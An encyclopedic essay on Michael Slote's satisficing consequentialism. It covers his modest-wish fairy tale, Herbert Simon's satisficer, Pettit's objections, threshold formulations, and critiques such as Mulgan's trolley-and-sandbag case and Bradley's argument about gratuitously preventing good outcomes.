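# Slote's modest-wish fairy tale and the case for satisficing consequentialism

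## What did Slote argue from the modest wish?

Satisficing consequentialism is the moral theory that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even when the agent could have brought about better ones. The American philosopher Michael Slote proposed it in 1984, in a symposium with the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*. Slote's best-known example is a fairy-tale hero who can wish for anything and wishes only for enough money to live comfortably. Slote held that this wish is not irrational, and that a person may therefore knowingly settle for less than the best without being irrational. He then argued that something similar is true of morality.

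Satisficing consequentialism is a form of act-consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarianism, which measures consequences by happiness or welfare, is the most familiar version. Act-consequentialists have usually added that an act is right only if no other available act has better consequences. Slote pointed out that this is a separate claim, since a person can believe that only consequences bear on rightness and still deny that they have to be the best.

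Maximizing consequentialism, which Slote called "optimizing", holds that whether an act is right depends on its consequences and that those consequences must be the best available. Satisficing consequentialism keeps the first claim but sets a lower requirement. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, a pair of lectures at Stanford, Slote (1985) defined it as the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are good enough compared with those of the other acts open to the agent.

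Many philosophers have wanted a lower requirement because of the demandingness objection, the complaint that maximizing consequentialism requires more sacrifice than morality can require. The money spent on an evening at the cinema would nearly always do more good if given to charity, so if only the best act is right, nearly every such evening is wrong. In a reference article on satisficing, Turri presents Slote's theory as one of several responses to this objection. But Slote's own argument starts with a person who has only his own welfare to consider.

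### Simon's satisficer

The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, who studied economics, psychology and organizations. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he objected that economists credited people with knowledge and powers of calculation that nobody has. A maximizer has to know the available alternatives and what would follow from each, and rank all the results on one consistent scale. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity.

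Simon (1978) summed up a less demanding procedure in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. The chooser forms an aspiration about how good an alternative he should find, then searches and chooses the first alternative that meets it. With experience, the aspiration rises where good alternatives are plentiful and falls where they are scarce, so a person who keeps failing to find anything satisfactory will in time settle for less.

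Simon's example was a homeowner who is selling a house and regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon himself raised the objection that a rational owner would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. One of his answers was that offers tend to come in one after another, and the owner may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, in which case the owner never gets to choose between the two prices. When several acceptable offers arrive on the same day, the owner in Simon's worked example takes the highest.

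Simon's satisficer thus stops looking early, but does not turn down something better that is already in hand. Michael Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a 2004 collection of essays by moral theorists, calls this use of the idea a "stopping rule" and gives the example of someone who is choosing a wine for dinner and stops at the first suitable bottle. A maximizer could approve of that, since the time saved can be put to other uses. Simon had shown that satisficing search can be restated as maximizing if the time and effort of searching are counted. He thought the restatement was of little use to real choosers, because someone who cannot work out the best option probably cannot work out the best moment to stop looking.

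### From the house to the wish

Slote wanted to defend sub-maximizing, which Simon had not done. To sub-maximize is to knowingly choose an option that one ranks below another available option. Slote approached the idea through a series of examples, which he discusses at length in the 1985 lectures.

Slote began with Simon's example of a man selling his house. The man is moving to another town and sets what he thinks is a good price, based on what he paid, what similar houses sell for and what his next home will cost. He could ask for somewhat more. Slote rules out the explanations an economist would look for. The man is not anxious about failing to sell, does not think the extra money would be too much trouble to get, and is not so rich that it would mean nothing to him. If a friend said that more money would be better for him, he would agree, but would say he is satisfied with a price that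 is good enough.

Simon's seller settles because he cannot foresee later offers, whereas Slote's settles because his wants are modest. But Slote's seller only refrains from trying for more, and does not refuse a higher offer. Slote brings the case closer to such a refusal by adding an estate agent with a firm bid. The buyer, who believes the seller is out of town, is content to wait three or four days for an answer, so the agent advises holding off in case a better offer comes. Although waiting carries no risk, the seller accepts at once. He gives up a chance of a better price, but still does not turn down an actual higher offer.

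Slote limits his claim about the house in a footnote. If bids of $80,000 and $90,000 are both firmly on offer, he says, the moderate seller may perfectly well take the $90,000. Holding out for a higher price can be a kind of "grubbing", but simply accepting one is not. In ordinary life, a seller also can never be sure they won't need the extra $10,000 later.

In Slote's next example, an office worker declines a free snack. It is mid-afternoon, and the worker had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor completely full. The employer keeps a refrigerator beside the desk stocked with free snacks. The worker would enjoy a candy bar and is not dieting, too busy or afraid of spoiling dinner, but does not take one. To make the refusal more explicit, Slote imagines a colleague offering the snack and the worker replying, "No, thank you, I'm just fine as I am." Simon's reasons for satisficing do not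 apply here, because the worker has no search to cut short and is not missing any information.

Slote distinguished this moderation from two better-known attitudes. The Epicureans recommended modest desires as a means to a pleasanter life overall, but the worker is not forgoing the candy bar to get more pleasure later. The worker is not an ascetic either, because an ascetic keeps his enjoyments low and deliberately leaves himself unsatisfied. The moderate person wants to be satisfied, prefers more to less up to a certain point, and has no wish to go beyond it.

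Slote admits that the snack example has a weakness. Someone who passes up a candy bar may not regard enjoying it at that moment as a good thing at all. In that case the worker has refused something more, but not something better. The pleasure is so small that it is hard to tell whether this is the case.

The fairy tale removes the doubt by making the difference larger. A hero with a single wish asks for a pot of gold, or for a million dollars at the values of 1900, or just for enough money to keep himself and his family comfortable for the rest of their lives. He could have asked for far more, and the difference is too large to dismiss as nothing. Asking for comfort also shows that he recognizes there are levels of wealth above it. Slote then has the grantor of the wish ask whether he is sure he would not like more money than that. The hero keeps to his request, so haste or a misunderstanding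 of the offer cannot explain it.

Slote's hero can admit that more wealth would make him better off and still not want it. This depends on a distinction between what a person wants and what is good for that person, which Slote notes we already rely on when we speak of self-sacrifice. A man may want more than anything to give up his life for others, but it does not follow that dying is good for him.

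Slote offers two related pieces of evidence that the wish is not irrational. People who hear such a story do not usually think the hero was irrational to ask for so little, and the tales themselves, though full of moralizing about human folly, do not in general criticize him for it. An obvious objection is that perhaps we admire the modest wisher for playing safe, since in some stories the greedy wisher gets nothing or gets his wish in a horrible form. Slote replies that there is no reason to suppose we are mistakenly crediting the hero with our own knowledge of how such stories go.

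That answers the rejoinder fairly well, but the evidence is still indirect. A storyteller may approve of a modest wish because modesty is likeable, without having any view about what reason requires. And a choice that does not seem foolish to people may still be irrational.

Slote claimed only that the hero's choice is not irrational. He did not claim that it is wiser than asking for as much as possible, and he allowed that a habit of maximizing may not be irrational either. He was arguing against the general principle that a rational person seeks what is best for himself when only his own good is at stake. He found this principle in both the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism. Because the principle is so general, one good counterexample is enough to refute it. Pettit denied that the wish was a counterexample, arguing that the hero has no reason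 to prefer moderate wealth to great wealth.

### From the chooser's own good to other people's

The office worker and the hero give up goods of their own, so one might think they are free to do so. (The hero's family also loses something, but Slote treats the wish as a choice about the hero's own well-being.) Settling for good enough is harder to defend in morality, where a person may be settling on behalf of somebody else. The 1984 paper gives two examples in which Slote thought this was still not wrong by ordinary moral standards.

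In one of Slote's examples, a family's car breaks down outside a hotel, and they don't have the money for a room. The manager gives them a satisfactory cabin for free, without finding out which of the empty cabins is best. The family also gets an ordinary dinner, though the hotel could have served them a finer one. Slote expected readers to think that the manager was kind and did nothing wrong in choosing that cabin or that dinner.

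The other example returns to the fairy tale. A warrior who has fought well in a good cause is dying, and the gods grant him a wish for those he leaves behind. He asks that his family be comfortably off. He could have asked for splendor, and his family, rather than he, will go without it. Slote did not believe common sense would accuse the warrior of wronging them or caring too little about them.

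Slote stipulates that the manager could have provided the better cabin and the better dinner without any sacrifice, and a dying man likewise loses nothing by making a larger wish. In the lectures, Slote generalizes to cases where the agent can do more good or less good for others. Doing more would require no personal sacrifice and would not break any moral rule that holds whatever the results, such as a rule against lying. According to Slote, ordinary people in such situations sometimes do the lesser good, and ordinary morality does not condemn them.

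This separates his argument from the demandingness objection. If the manager had needed to stay up all night to prepare the better cabin, we could say that morality does not require so much of a tired person. But no such sacrifice was needed, so if the manager still does no wrong, morality does not require the best even when it can be done without sacrifice. A critic who objects only to the sacrifices that maximizing consequentialism demands does not need so strong a claim, and could say both that the warrior ought to have asked for more and that a person of modest means need not give away most of her income. Slote's claim also faces a problem that the demandingness objection does not, which is that his theory lets people prevent a better outcome for the sake of a worse one. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argued that this is true of every version he could formulate.

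Slote argued by analogy from prudence to morality, so a person could accept the modest wish and reject the ordinary dinner. He thought satisficing consequentialism draws support both from whatever can be said for moderation in one's own affairs and from everyday morality, which already allows moral satisficing. But everyday morality is not consequentialist, and the manager may be blameless by its standards for reasons that a consequentialist cannot use. Perhaps the family had no claim to a free cabin, so any decent cabin was a gift. A consequentialist who wants the same verdict has to justify it by the goodness of the results alone.

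### How good is good enough?

A satisficing theory needs a standard for "good enough", and Slote started from one he found in Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. In the opening chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham wrote that an action conforms to the principle of utility when its tendency to increase happiness is greater than its tendency to diminish it. Read literally, this requires only that an act do more good than harm, not that it produce the greatest happiness. Slote welcomed the passage as a sign that consequentialism need not maximize, but he thought it a poor standard because it ignores what else the agent could have done.

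Suppose an official can choose between three policies, which would add 1, 90 or 100 units of happiness on balance. By Bentham's wording all three are right, even the one that does almost no good. Maximizing consequentialism permits only the policy worth 100. A rule that an act must achieve at least 80 percent of the best available result would let the official choose 90 or 100, but not 1.

Bentham's wording sets an absolute threshold, which fixes "good enough" at one level whatever the alternatives are. His level is zero, but an absolute threshold could be higher. The 80 percent rule sets a comparative threshold, which counts an outcome as good enough if it is close enough to the best one available. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka worked out when the two thresholds agree and when they differ. The table shows his three kinds of case, with an absolute threshold of 50 and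 a comparative threshold of 80 percent of the best.

| Value of the available outcomes | Permitted by the absolute threshold | Permitted by the comparative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 55, 65 | 55 or 65 | 55 or 65 |
| 10, 35, 40 | only 40 | 35 or 40 |
| 60, 90, 100 | any of them | 90 or 100 |

In the middle row, no option reaches 50. Hurka takes the absolute version to require the agent to do everything possible to improve matters, as maximizing does, rather than to imply that every available act is wrong. So the absolute threshold is strict when things are bad and requires nothing once they are good, while the comparative threshold requires a fair share of the possible good in both situations.

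Hurka reads Slote as making claims of both kinds, and the lectures support this reading. Slote writes there that an act may be acceptable if its consequences are "very good and close enough to the best" that the agent can accomplish. "Very good" sounds like a fixed level, while "close enough to the best" is a comparison. His examples do not all fit the comparative standard. The hero needs the same amount of money for a comfortable life however generous the grantor is, so if he could have asked for a fortune a thousand times as large, his wish may come nowhere near the best available. The same is true of the warrior's wish. Both wishes easily meet an absolute threshold, but whether they meet a comparative one depends on how much people who are already comfortable would benefit from additional wealth. The manager's cabin meets either standard, as long as the best cabin in the hotel is not very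 much better.

### What the theory would permit

Slote claimed that satisficing consequentialism has two advantages over maximizing consequentialism. One concerns people who do a great deal of good, but not the most they could. In the 1984 paper, he considers a doctor who chooses to work in India but would do even more good elsewhere. Maximizing consequentialism implies that the doctor acts wrongly, which is a strange thing to say about someone who has given up an easier career to treat the sick. Under satisficing consequentialism, the choice may be right if the doctor does enough good in India.

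The other advantage is that satisficing leaves room for supererogatory acts, which are morally better than what is required. The usual examples are heroic or saintly acts, such as a passer-by risking death to rescue a stranger. Byron explains that maximizing consequentialism has trouble with such acts because it always requires the best one available. Nobody can do more than that, so the rescue must be either a duty or a mistake. A satisficing theory can require less than the best possible act, so acts better than the required minimum are supererogatory. The doctor who leaves India for the place of greatest need would be an example. In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case grants that a threshold below the best allows for supererogatory acts, but disputes that it makes the theory any less demanding.

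Byron also notes that a maximizer can give up the category of acts that go beyond duty. The category belongs most naturally to theories built around duties, and someone who thinks only about outcomes may see no loss in doing without it. The advantage therefore matters most to readers who, like Slote, want a consequentialism close to everyday moral judgment.

Slote described his 1984 account as only a crude sketch. His definition does not specify how close to the best an act must come, or whether the required closeness should depend on the stakes. If it should, a manager choosing a cabin might have more latitude than a doctor choosing where to save lives.

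## Is it rational to ask for less than one could have?

Pettit's reply, also published in 1984, granted that settling for good enough is often sensible. People who make a habit of it find decisions easier and become more moderate, and Pettit thought these benefits could justify the habit. He called them by-products because they come from the way a person chooses rather than from the thing chosen. For example, a diner who orders the first appealing dish on the menu may have a more relaxed evening because of how she ordered.

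Slote disputed Pettit's other claim, that satisficing is irrational when no such benefit justifies it. He agreed that people who try to get the most out of every situation may end up worse off, because they suffer anxieties that a more casual person avoids. But a maximizer can accept that too. Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* takes an example from a 1986 paper by Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan. A person whose ultimate aim is to get as much good as possible may learn that she can do so only by developing a habit of aiming at the good enough for its own sake. She then has a maximizing reason to develop the habit. Slote's hero is different, because he makes a single wish and is not trying to save himself trouble or improve his character.

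### Why Pettit thought the wish irrational

Pettit argued that the hero has no reason to prefer what he asks for. The hero can explain choosing moderate wealth by saying that it is good enough. But great wealth is also good enough, so this reason does not favor one over the other. The only difference that seems to matter is that great wealth is better, which favors asking for more.

He also argued that ranking one option above another loses its meaning if a person then picks the lower one when other things are equal. In the introduction to his collection, Byron illustrates the puzzle with wine. Suppose he has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and, all things considered, now prefers the Zinfandel. Slote's view seems to permit him to open the Shiraz because it is satisfactory. But many theorists think that preferring the Zinfandel means being disposed to choose it when the time comes.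 If he reaches for the Shiraz, it is natural to conclude that he preferred the Shiraz after all.

Pettit offered other explanations of the wish. The hero may be superstitious about asking for too much, or he may believe that moderate wealth is the best amount to have. Either explanation would make the wish reasonable without making it a case of knowingly choosing something worse.

Pettit also complained that Slote's chooser does all the work of comparing the options and then gives up the benefit, whereas Simon's house seller at least saves himself further searching. This is the weakest of Pettit's points, because the hero never claimed to be saving effort, and it takes no effort to see that a vast fortune is more than a comfortable income. But it does raise a problem for Slote's later claim, in his second Stanford lecture, that moderate people deserve praise for their spontaneity because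 they typically take the first satisfactory option they notice and do not look at the rest. The hero does not fit that description, since he sticks to his request when the grantor asks whether he would like more.

### Slote's answers

Slote agreed that some modest wishers have the motives Pettit suggested, such as fear of offending the grantor or of being corrupted by too much money. But he objected to assuming that all of them must have a motive of this kind. He compared the assumption to psychological egoism, the theory that people always seek their own greatest good even when they seem to be sacrificing it. Philosophers once defended that theory as though it were true by definition. Most now take altruism at face value unless some future psychology shows it to be an illusion, and Slote asked them to treat moderation the same way.

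The comparison also answers a more technical objection, that the hero is maximizing after all because he is satisfying his preferences as fully as he can, and one of them is not to have much more than he needs. Slote replied that the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion, which nobody accepts, that a man who dies for others is pursuing his own good because he preferred to die so that they could live.

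This is a good defense of the claim that people like the hero exist, but it does less to show that they are rational. An altruist can cite the benefit to someone else as a reason for a sacrifice, whereas nobody gains from the hero's restraint.

Slote's direct reply to the charge that the hero lacks a reason began with Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to go to one first. He recalled reading that the British politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes deciding between a left-hand and a right-hand staircase that both led up to the party he was attending. Taking either would have been rational, so a rational person does not always need a reason to choose one option over another.

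Balfour's staircases refute a very general principle, but Pettit needs only the narrower principle that a person must have some reason to choose the option he thinks is worse. The staircases were equally good, so they are no counterexample to it. The hero, however, believes that great wealth would make him better off, so the narrower principle applies to his choice.

Slote's more important reply was that the hero does have a reason. Great wealth is "much more than she needs", and a moderate person can treat that fact as a reason to turn it down. This reason will not appeal to someone who always wants the most, but Slote pointed out that reasons to help others do not appeal to an egoist either, and they are still real. He thought people give the same kind of reason in ordinary speech, as when someone whose host keeps pressing a second dessert on him finally says "Who needs it?" in exasperation.

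Slote later called this a reason of non-need. What counts as more than a person needs depends on her background and social circumstances, not just on what she requires to live, since people don't refuse dinner just because two meals a day are enough to survive on.

To show that lack of need is itself a reason, Slote looked for a case in which nothing else is at stake. Someone offers you one or two free copies of the morning paper. Nobody else will go without, the extra copy is no trouble to carry or throw away, and you are not worried about losing the first. You are equally well off either way, yet many people would take only one. Slote attributes this to a reluctance to take more than we need when we can have all we need without doing so.

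He then considered the objection that lack of need might break a tie between equally good options but never outweigh a difference in well-being. In that case, it could justify taking one newspaper but not asking for a smaller fortune. Slote compared this with Sidgwick's view that equality matters only when two acts would produce the same total happiness. Slote thought Sidgwick's view was an unstable compromise, because if equality matters in its own right, it should sometimes outweigh a little happiness, and if it does not, it should not break ties either. He applied the same reasoning to lack of need.

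But some considerations are only tie-breakers. A person may pick a blue toothbrush over an equally good red one because she likes blue, without being willing to accept a worse toothbrush to get that color. The newspaper case also has a simpler explanation. A second copy is useless, so there is no reason to take it, which is different from having a reason to refuse it. The hero does have some reason to take the larger fortune, so he needs a reason to refuse it.

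Another reason for moderation, according to Slote, is that a person's present state is satisfactory. Suppose an overeager hotel employee offers to exchange your newspaper for an identical copy. You decline because you are fine with the one you have, not because you don't need a paper. This helps explain why the office worker refuses the candy bar, but it does not help the hero. He has neither moderate nor great wealth yet, so, as Slote noted, the choice between them does not involve keeping things as they are. The defense of the wish therefore rests on lack of need alone.

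Some philosophers disagree with Slote that such choices are reasonable. In a 2006 review of Byron's collection, Alexandra Couto wrote that it would be irrational to prefer a life with a good career to one with an excellent career, all else being equal. If people who are content with their careers seem reasonable to us, she suggested, we may be assuming that a better career would have drawbacks. She also imagined pills that give people knowledge without effort. Someone who values geographical knowledge but takes a pill with six units of it instead of one with twelve does not seem admirably moderate. Slote's examples mostly concern food and money, which people commonly think one can have too much of, and his verdict is less appealing for goods that people do not think of that way.

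### Do Slote and Pettit disagree?

Pettit ranks options all things considered, counting everything the chooser sees as a point for or against each one, while Slote ranks them by how well off the chooser would be. The hero can therefore put great wealth first on Slote's ranking and moderate wealth first on Pettit's, if he counts "much more than I need" as a point against great wealth. He then has a reason for his preference and still acts on his overall ranking, so he is not doing what Pettit called irrational.

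Slote came close to saying this himself in discussing weakness of will. On the American philosopher Donald Davidson's account, a person is weak-willed if she intentionally does one thing while believing that it would be better to do something else. Slote argued that the hero only seems to fit this description, because "option" can mean either an act or its result. The hero believes that great wealth would be a better result for him, but he need not believe that asking for it would be a better act. According to Slote, he can think that he has done the best thing he could, much as someone who sacrifices her own interests for others can.

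Slote also said that the moderate person, other things being equal, prefers what is better for himself. He takes great wealth if the only alternative is dire poverty. Slote similarly conceded, in answer to the philosophers Alan Donagan and Jonathan Glover, that the moderate seller may take the higher of two firm bids. The fairy tale stipulates that the hero will need nothing more, but a real seller has no such guarantee. When Slote's moderate person might need more, he chooses the better option, as Pettit would expect.

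So Slote concedes most of what Pettit wanted when he treats lack of need as a reason. He no longer has an example of someone who rationally picks the lesser option without any reason to prefer it. The two still disagree about which reasons are good enough. Pettit allowed benefits such as easier decisions and a habit of moderation, but lack of need is not a benefit. Slote granted that a moderate person may enjoy a feeling of self-sufficiency, but he denied that she is moderate in order to get it, or that it always compensates for what she gives up. If he is right that lack of need can outweigh well-being, he has still refuted the general principle he found in Sidgwick and Rawls.

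Tucker distinguishes two ways of choosing less than one could have while knowing exactly what the options are and how they rank. In what he calls motivated sub-maximizing, a person wants as much of some good as she can get, but accepts less because of a countervailing consideration, such as another person's rights or a special concern for her family. In satisficing, as Tucker uses the word, a person aims at a certain amount of the good purely for its own sake, and takes a lesser option because it provides that amount. Most philosophers accept that motivated sub-maximizing can be rational, so the dispute should be about satisficing in Tucker's sense. Tucker argues that nearly everyone who has claimed to defend satisficing has defended something closer to motivated sub-maximizing.

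In *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)* (2016), Tucker thought that Slote defended satisficing. He withdrew this a year later, citing *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), where Slote held that we have a standing reason to choose what is best for us and that lack of need is an independent reason against doing so. Lack of need therefore works as a countervailing consideration. Slote's hero doesn't perfectly match Tucker's motivated sub-maximizer, since the hero has no desire for more than a comfortable life, whereas the sub-maximizer is still trying to get as much as she can. But Tucker seems right that Slote relied on the hero having a reason against great wealth.

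The wish may be defensible without such a reason. Pettit assumed that a person needs some countervailing reason to choose a worse option over a better one. Tucker replies that some reasons can require a choice, while others may only justify it. The great pain of an operation is a reason of the first kind, because it makes having the operation wrong unless something outweighs the pain. A reason that only justifies a choice makes it acceptable without making it wrong to choose otherwise. Tucker suggests that well-being provides both kinds of reason. Until a person is well off, she is required to choose improvements in her well-being unless something counts against doing so. Beyond that point, she is justified in choosing them but not required to.

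On this view, the hero must ask for enough to live well. He may ask for more, but he needs no objection to great wealth to ask only for that much. His reason for the modest wish is the good life it would bring. Tucker points out that a single reason often supports several choices. If I can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack, and only the total matters, the value of those 50 units equally justifies helping either one.

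Tucker claims that the view is coherent and that critics such as Pettit have assumed it is false without arguing against it. He does not claim to have shown that it is true, and he calls the result "a kind of stalemate". Accepting the view means believing that a person's reasons to improve her own life no longer require her to do so once it is good enough. Whether readers believe this will probably depend on whether they already find the modest wish reasonable or agree with Pettit.

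### A wish with no upper limit

In the version discussed so far, the hero could have asked for the best outcome and chose not to. In other versions, there is no best outcome. Suppose a genie will give a woman any degree of well-being she names, with no upper limit. If she asks for a million units, she could have asked for a million and one just as easily, and the same is true of any number she names.

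Roy Sorensen concluded in 2006 that any choice she makes is irrational, because there is no best one. Several others, including David Schmidtz, Bruce Langtry and Slote himself, have held that she can rationally pick an arbitrarily high number. In his 2016 paper, Tucker defends their view by distinguishing the quality of a choice from the quality of the option chosen. There is always a better option, but it does not follow that there is always a more rational choice. If she wants her life to be as good as possible, the most she can do is name a very high number, which is much better than refusing the offer. Tucker treats the absence of a best option as a countervailing consideration, so this is another case of motivated sub-maximizing.

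Tucker's view is more useful to the woman with the wish. If every answer is irrational, including a refusal, then knowing that an answer is irrational doesn't help her choose. Someone who agrees with Sorensen could add that some answers are much more irrational than others and she should avoid the worst of them. But then the two sides would give her nearly the same advice, and would disagree mainly about whether a person can be condemned for failing to do the impossible.

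The unlimited wish does little to justify the modest request of Slote's hero, though. It shows that even a maximizer must sometimes settle for less than she could have had, but she would settle for an enormous amount, not a comfortable income. In a footnote to his lectures, Slote made the related point that a person who does not know how much each extra dollar would benefit him cannot tell which sum would be best. Unless he may simply wish for his own greatest well-being, he has to settle for some amount without knowing that it is the best. This uncertainty should make him less confident about any particular sum, but it gives him no reason to ask for a modest one.

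The same problem arises for moral theories. In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable*, Gustafsson considers the principle that a moral theory should never make it impossible to avoid acting wrongly. He restricts it to situations with finitely many possible acts. When there are infinitely many acts and each has a worse outcome than some other, he says, it is arguably plausible that all of them would be wrong. Maximizing consequentialism implies that they are all wrong, since it permits only the best act and there isn't one.

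Bradley pointed out that satisficing consequentialism can avoid this result if its threshold is absolute. Suppose the possible outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. With an absolute threshold of 50, any act that produces 50 or more is right. A comparative threshold of 80 percent of the best outcome does not work, because there is no best outcome. Comparing each outcome with the others does not help either, since an outcome worth 50 is half as good as one worth 100, which is half as good as one worth 200, and so on.

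But an absolute threshold works only if some outcome reaches it. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the outcomes are worth 39, 39.5, 39.67 and so on, approaching 40 without reaching it. On Hurka's reading, the agent must then do everything possible to improve matters, and once again there is no best act. A comparative threshold does better here if it measures outcomes against the ceiling of 40. Eighty percent of 40 is 32, so every act in the series would be right.

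### What Slote came to think

By 2004, most philosophers who wrote about satisficing had sided with Pettit. According to Couto's review, Byron, Schmidtz, James Dreier and Jan Narveson all held in Byron's collection that settling for less can be rational only if it serves some larger maximizing aim. In *Two Views of Satisficing*, his contribution to the volume, Slote (2004) called his own opposing view "decidedly the minority view". He did not withdraw it, but he declined to continue the debate and turned to a different distinction.

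Slote seems to have abandoned satisficing consequentialism, as Bradley remarked in 2006. He need not give up the modest wish as well, since only an analogy connected the two. In his lectures, he described a moderate person's reasons for taking less as "non-consequentialist". The hero may turn down a fortune because he does not need it, but a consequentialist choosing between two outcomes for other people cannot appeal to that kind of reason.

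## Can an act be right when a better one was available?

Slote's moral claim could be true even if Pettit is right about the wish. Slote relied on an analogy between the moral case and the wish, and Tim Mulgan argued in 1993 that the analogy is mistaken. According to Mulgan, when we say someone has done enough for others, we mean that she has made enough effort, not that the outcome is good enough. Slote could not adopt that meaning without giving up the idea that only consequences count.

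Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, kept the moral claim and rejected the rational one. He thought both risk making no sense, because it is hard to call one option better than another without already assuming that a person should aim at it. If "better" just means "the one to aim at", nobody can be right to aim at something worse. Dreier thought the moral claim avoids this problem because common sense already allows people to skip supererogatory acts.

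Dreier's example is a stranger whose hat has blown away. A perfectly kind person would see reason to fetch it and no reason not to, but a person can be perfectly just without fetching it. Dreier suggested that we take the kind person's point of view when we say which act is better, and the just person's when we say which acts are wrong.

Dorsey (2013), in *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It*, objected that Dreier's account leaves out the cost of helping. Suppose a soldier throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. He does more than his duty because it costs him his life. If he could have saved them at no cost, he would have been required to. Yet on Dreier's account, justice gives him no reason to save them in either case. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz, in *Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons*, make the same objection with a hundred children whom someone could rescue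 at no cost, and they consider it decisive. Dreier's account would allow Slote's dying warrior to make a modest wish for his family, but the same principle would allow someone to leave the children to die.

### Mary, Bob and the sandbags

Mulgan also raised the best-known objection to satisficing consequentialism itself, that it permits murder. In his 2001 example, a trolley with ten passengers is heading for a cliff, and all ten will die unless Mary acts. She is on a bridge over the line with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and an innocent bystander named Bob. None of her options requires her to sacrifice anything.

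| What Mary does | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Throws the heavy sandbag | Nobody |
| Throws the light sandbag | Two passengers |
| Throws Bob | Bob and one passenger |
| Shoots Bob, whose body stops the trolley | Bob |

Only throwing the heavy bag is acceptable. But a theory that requires only good enough results might well let Mary throw the light one, which saves eight of the ten. Shooting Bob leads to one death instead of two, so the theory would have to permit that as well. In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater puts the value of shooting Bob at about 90 percent of the best result, counting ten lives saved and one lost. A satisficer could forbid the shooting by raising the threshold, but the theory would then be almost as demanding as maximizing.

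Maximizing consequentialism has trouble with murder too, since it seems to require a surgeon to secretly kill a bystander whose organs would save five patients. Slater points out that a maximizer can at least reply that this killing has the best result. A satisficer would be defending Bob's murder even though Mary had an option that was better by the satisficer's own standard.

### Preventing a better outcome

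Bradley showed in 2006 that the problem does not depend on killing. Let *u*(*a*) be the value of the outcome of an act *a*, and let *M* be the value of the best available outcome. Bradley stated the absolute threshold as follows, where *n* is a fixed number:

*a* is right if and only if *u*(*a*) ≥ *n* or *u*(*a*) = *M*.

In words, an act is right if its outcome reaches the level *n*, or if no available act would do better. The second condition covers situations in which nothing reaches the level. One of Bradley's comparative versions lets an act fall short of the best by no more than a fixed amount *n*, which is greater than zero:

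*a* is right if and only if *u*(*a*) + *n* ≥ *M*.

Suppose the absolute threshold is 20. If a man stays on his couch, the outcome will be worth 100. He can also get up and interfere, which would reduce it to 20. Both outcomes reach the threshold, so both acts are right, even if he gains nothing by interfering. Bradley called this the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

A comparative threshold reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Suppose a theory permits a shortfall of one tenth of the range between the best and worst available outcomes. If the man can only produce outcomes worth 100 or 90, the range is 10 and the permitted shortfall is 1, so he must not choose 90. If he also has a third option worth 0, the range becomes 100 and the permitted shortfall 10. Adding a much worse option therefore permits him to choose 90 for no reason.

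It doesn't help to add that an act must not leave the world worse than it was. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers, 2010) gives a counterexample to a rule of this kind. Smith eats a cookie and enjoys it, so things have not become worse. But if he had left it alone, he would have had just as much pleasure and others would have had more.

Bradley also explained why Slote's examples are persuasive in spite of this. In each, the agent only fails to provide a good. The hotel manager never takes the better cabin away from the family. Suppose he had put them in the best cabin by chance and then, for no reason, moved them to an ordinary one. Apart from the bother of moving, the result is the same as in Slote's story, but the manager no longer seems kind. Many people think it is worse to prevent a good than to fail to provide it. A consequentialist cannot say so when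 the results are equally good, so he must judge the two managers alike.

### Letting the agent's sacrifice decide

In *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, Turri replied to Mulgan by adding the condition that no outcome counts as good enough if the agent could have produced a better one without giving up anything that matters appreciably to her. Mary sacrifices nothing by throwing the heavy sandbag, so no worse outcome counts as good enough.

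Turri then considered a version of the case in which Mary has a weak spine and throwing the heavy bag would paralyze her. Here his condition no longer rules out shooting Bob. He replied that this doesn't make the shooting permissible, because the condition is necessary for an outcome to be good enough but may not be sufficient. He added that it is unclear whether this Mary must throw the heavy bag. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether she may shoot Bob. She might be permitted to let the trolley go but not to shoot him, and a consequentialist will find this hard to explain, since shooting him saves ten people.

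Bradley discussed a similar proposal, which he traced to a conversation with the philosopher Garrett Cullity. On this version, an act that reaches the threshold is right if every better alternative would be worse for the agent. This doesn't permit anyone to prevent a better outcome gratuitously, because the agent must benefit from doing so. But Bradley thought it permits selfish acts that are plainly wrong. Suppose the threshold is 20, and a man has an envelope of cash that a friend has asked him to deliver to a charity. Delivering it would produce an outcome worth 100, while keeping it would produce one worth 40 and make him a little better off. Since 40 is above the threshold and delivering the money would be worse for him, the proposal permits him to keep it.

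Rogers calls such acts inappropriate rather than gratuitous, because the agent has a reason for them but not a good enough one. His own version lets a person do less than the best only when doing the best would make her worse off to a "comparatively significant" degree. This rules out keeping the envelope, but Rogers admits he has no exact way to tell which sacrifices are significant.

Mulgan objected that a theory of this kind is not consequentialist, because it defines a person's obligations partly by how much they burden her. Rogers replied that the burden is one of the consequences of her act. That is true, but consequentialists usually give a burden the same weight whoever bears it. In the theories Mulgan criticized, a burden on the agent can excuse her from doing what is best, while an equal burden on a stranger only makes the outcome somewhat less good.

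### Limiting effort

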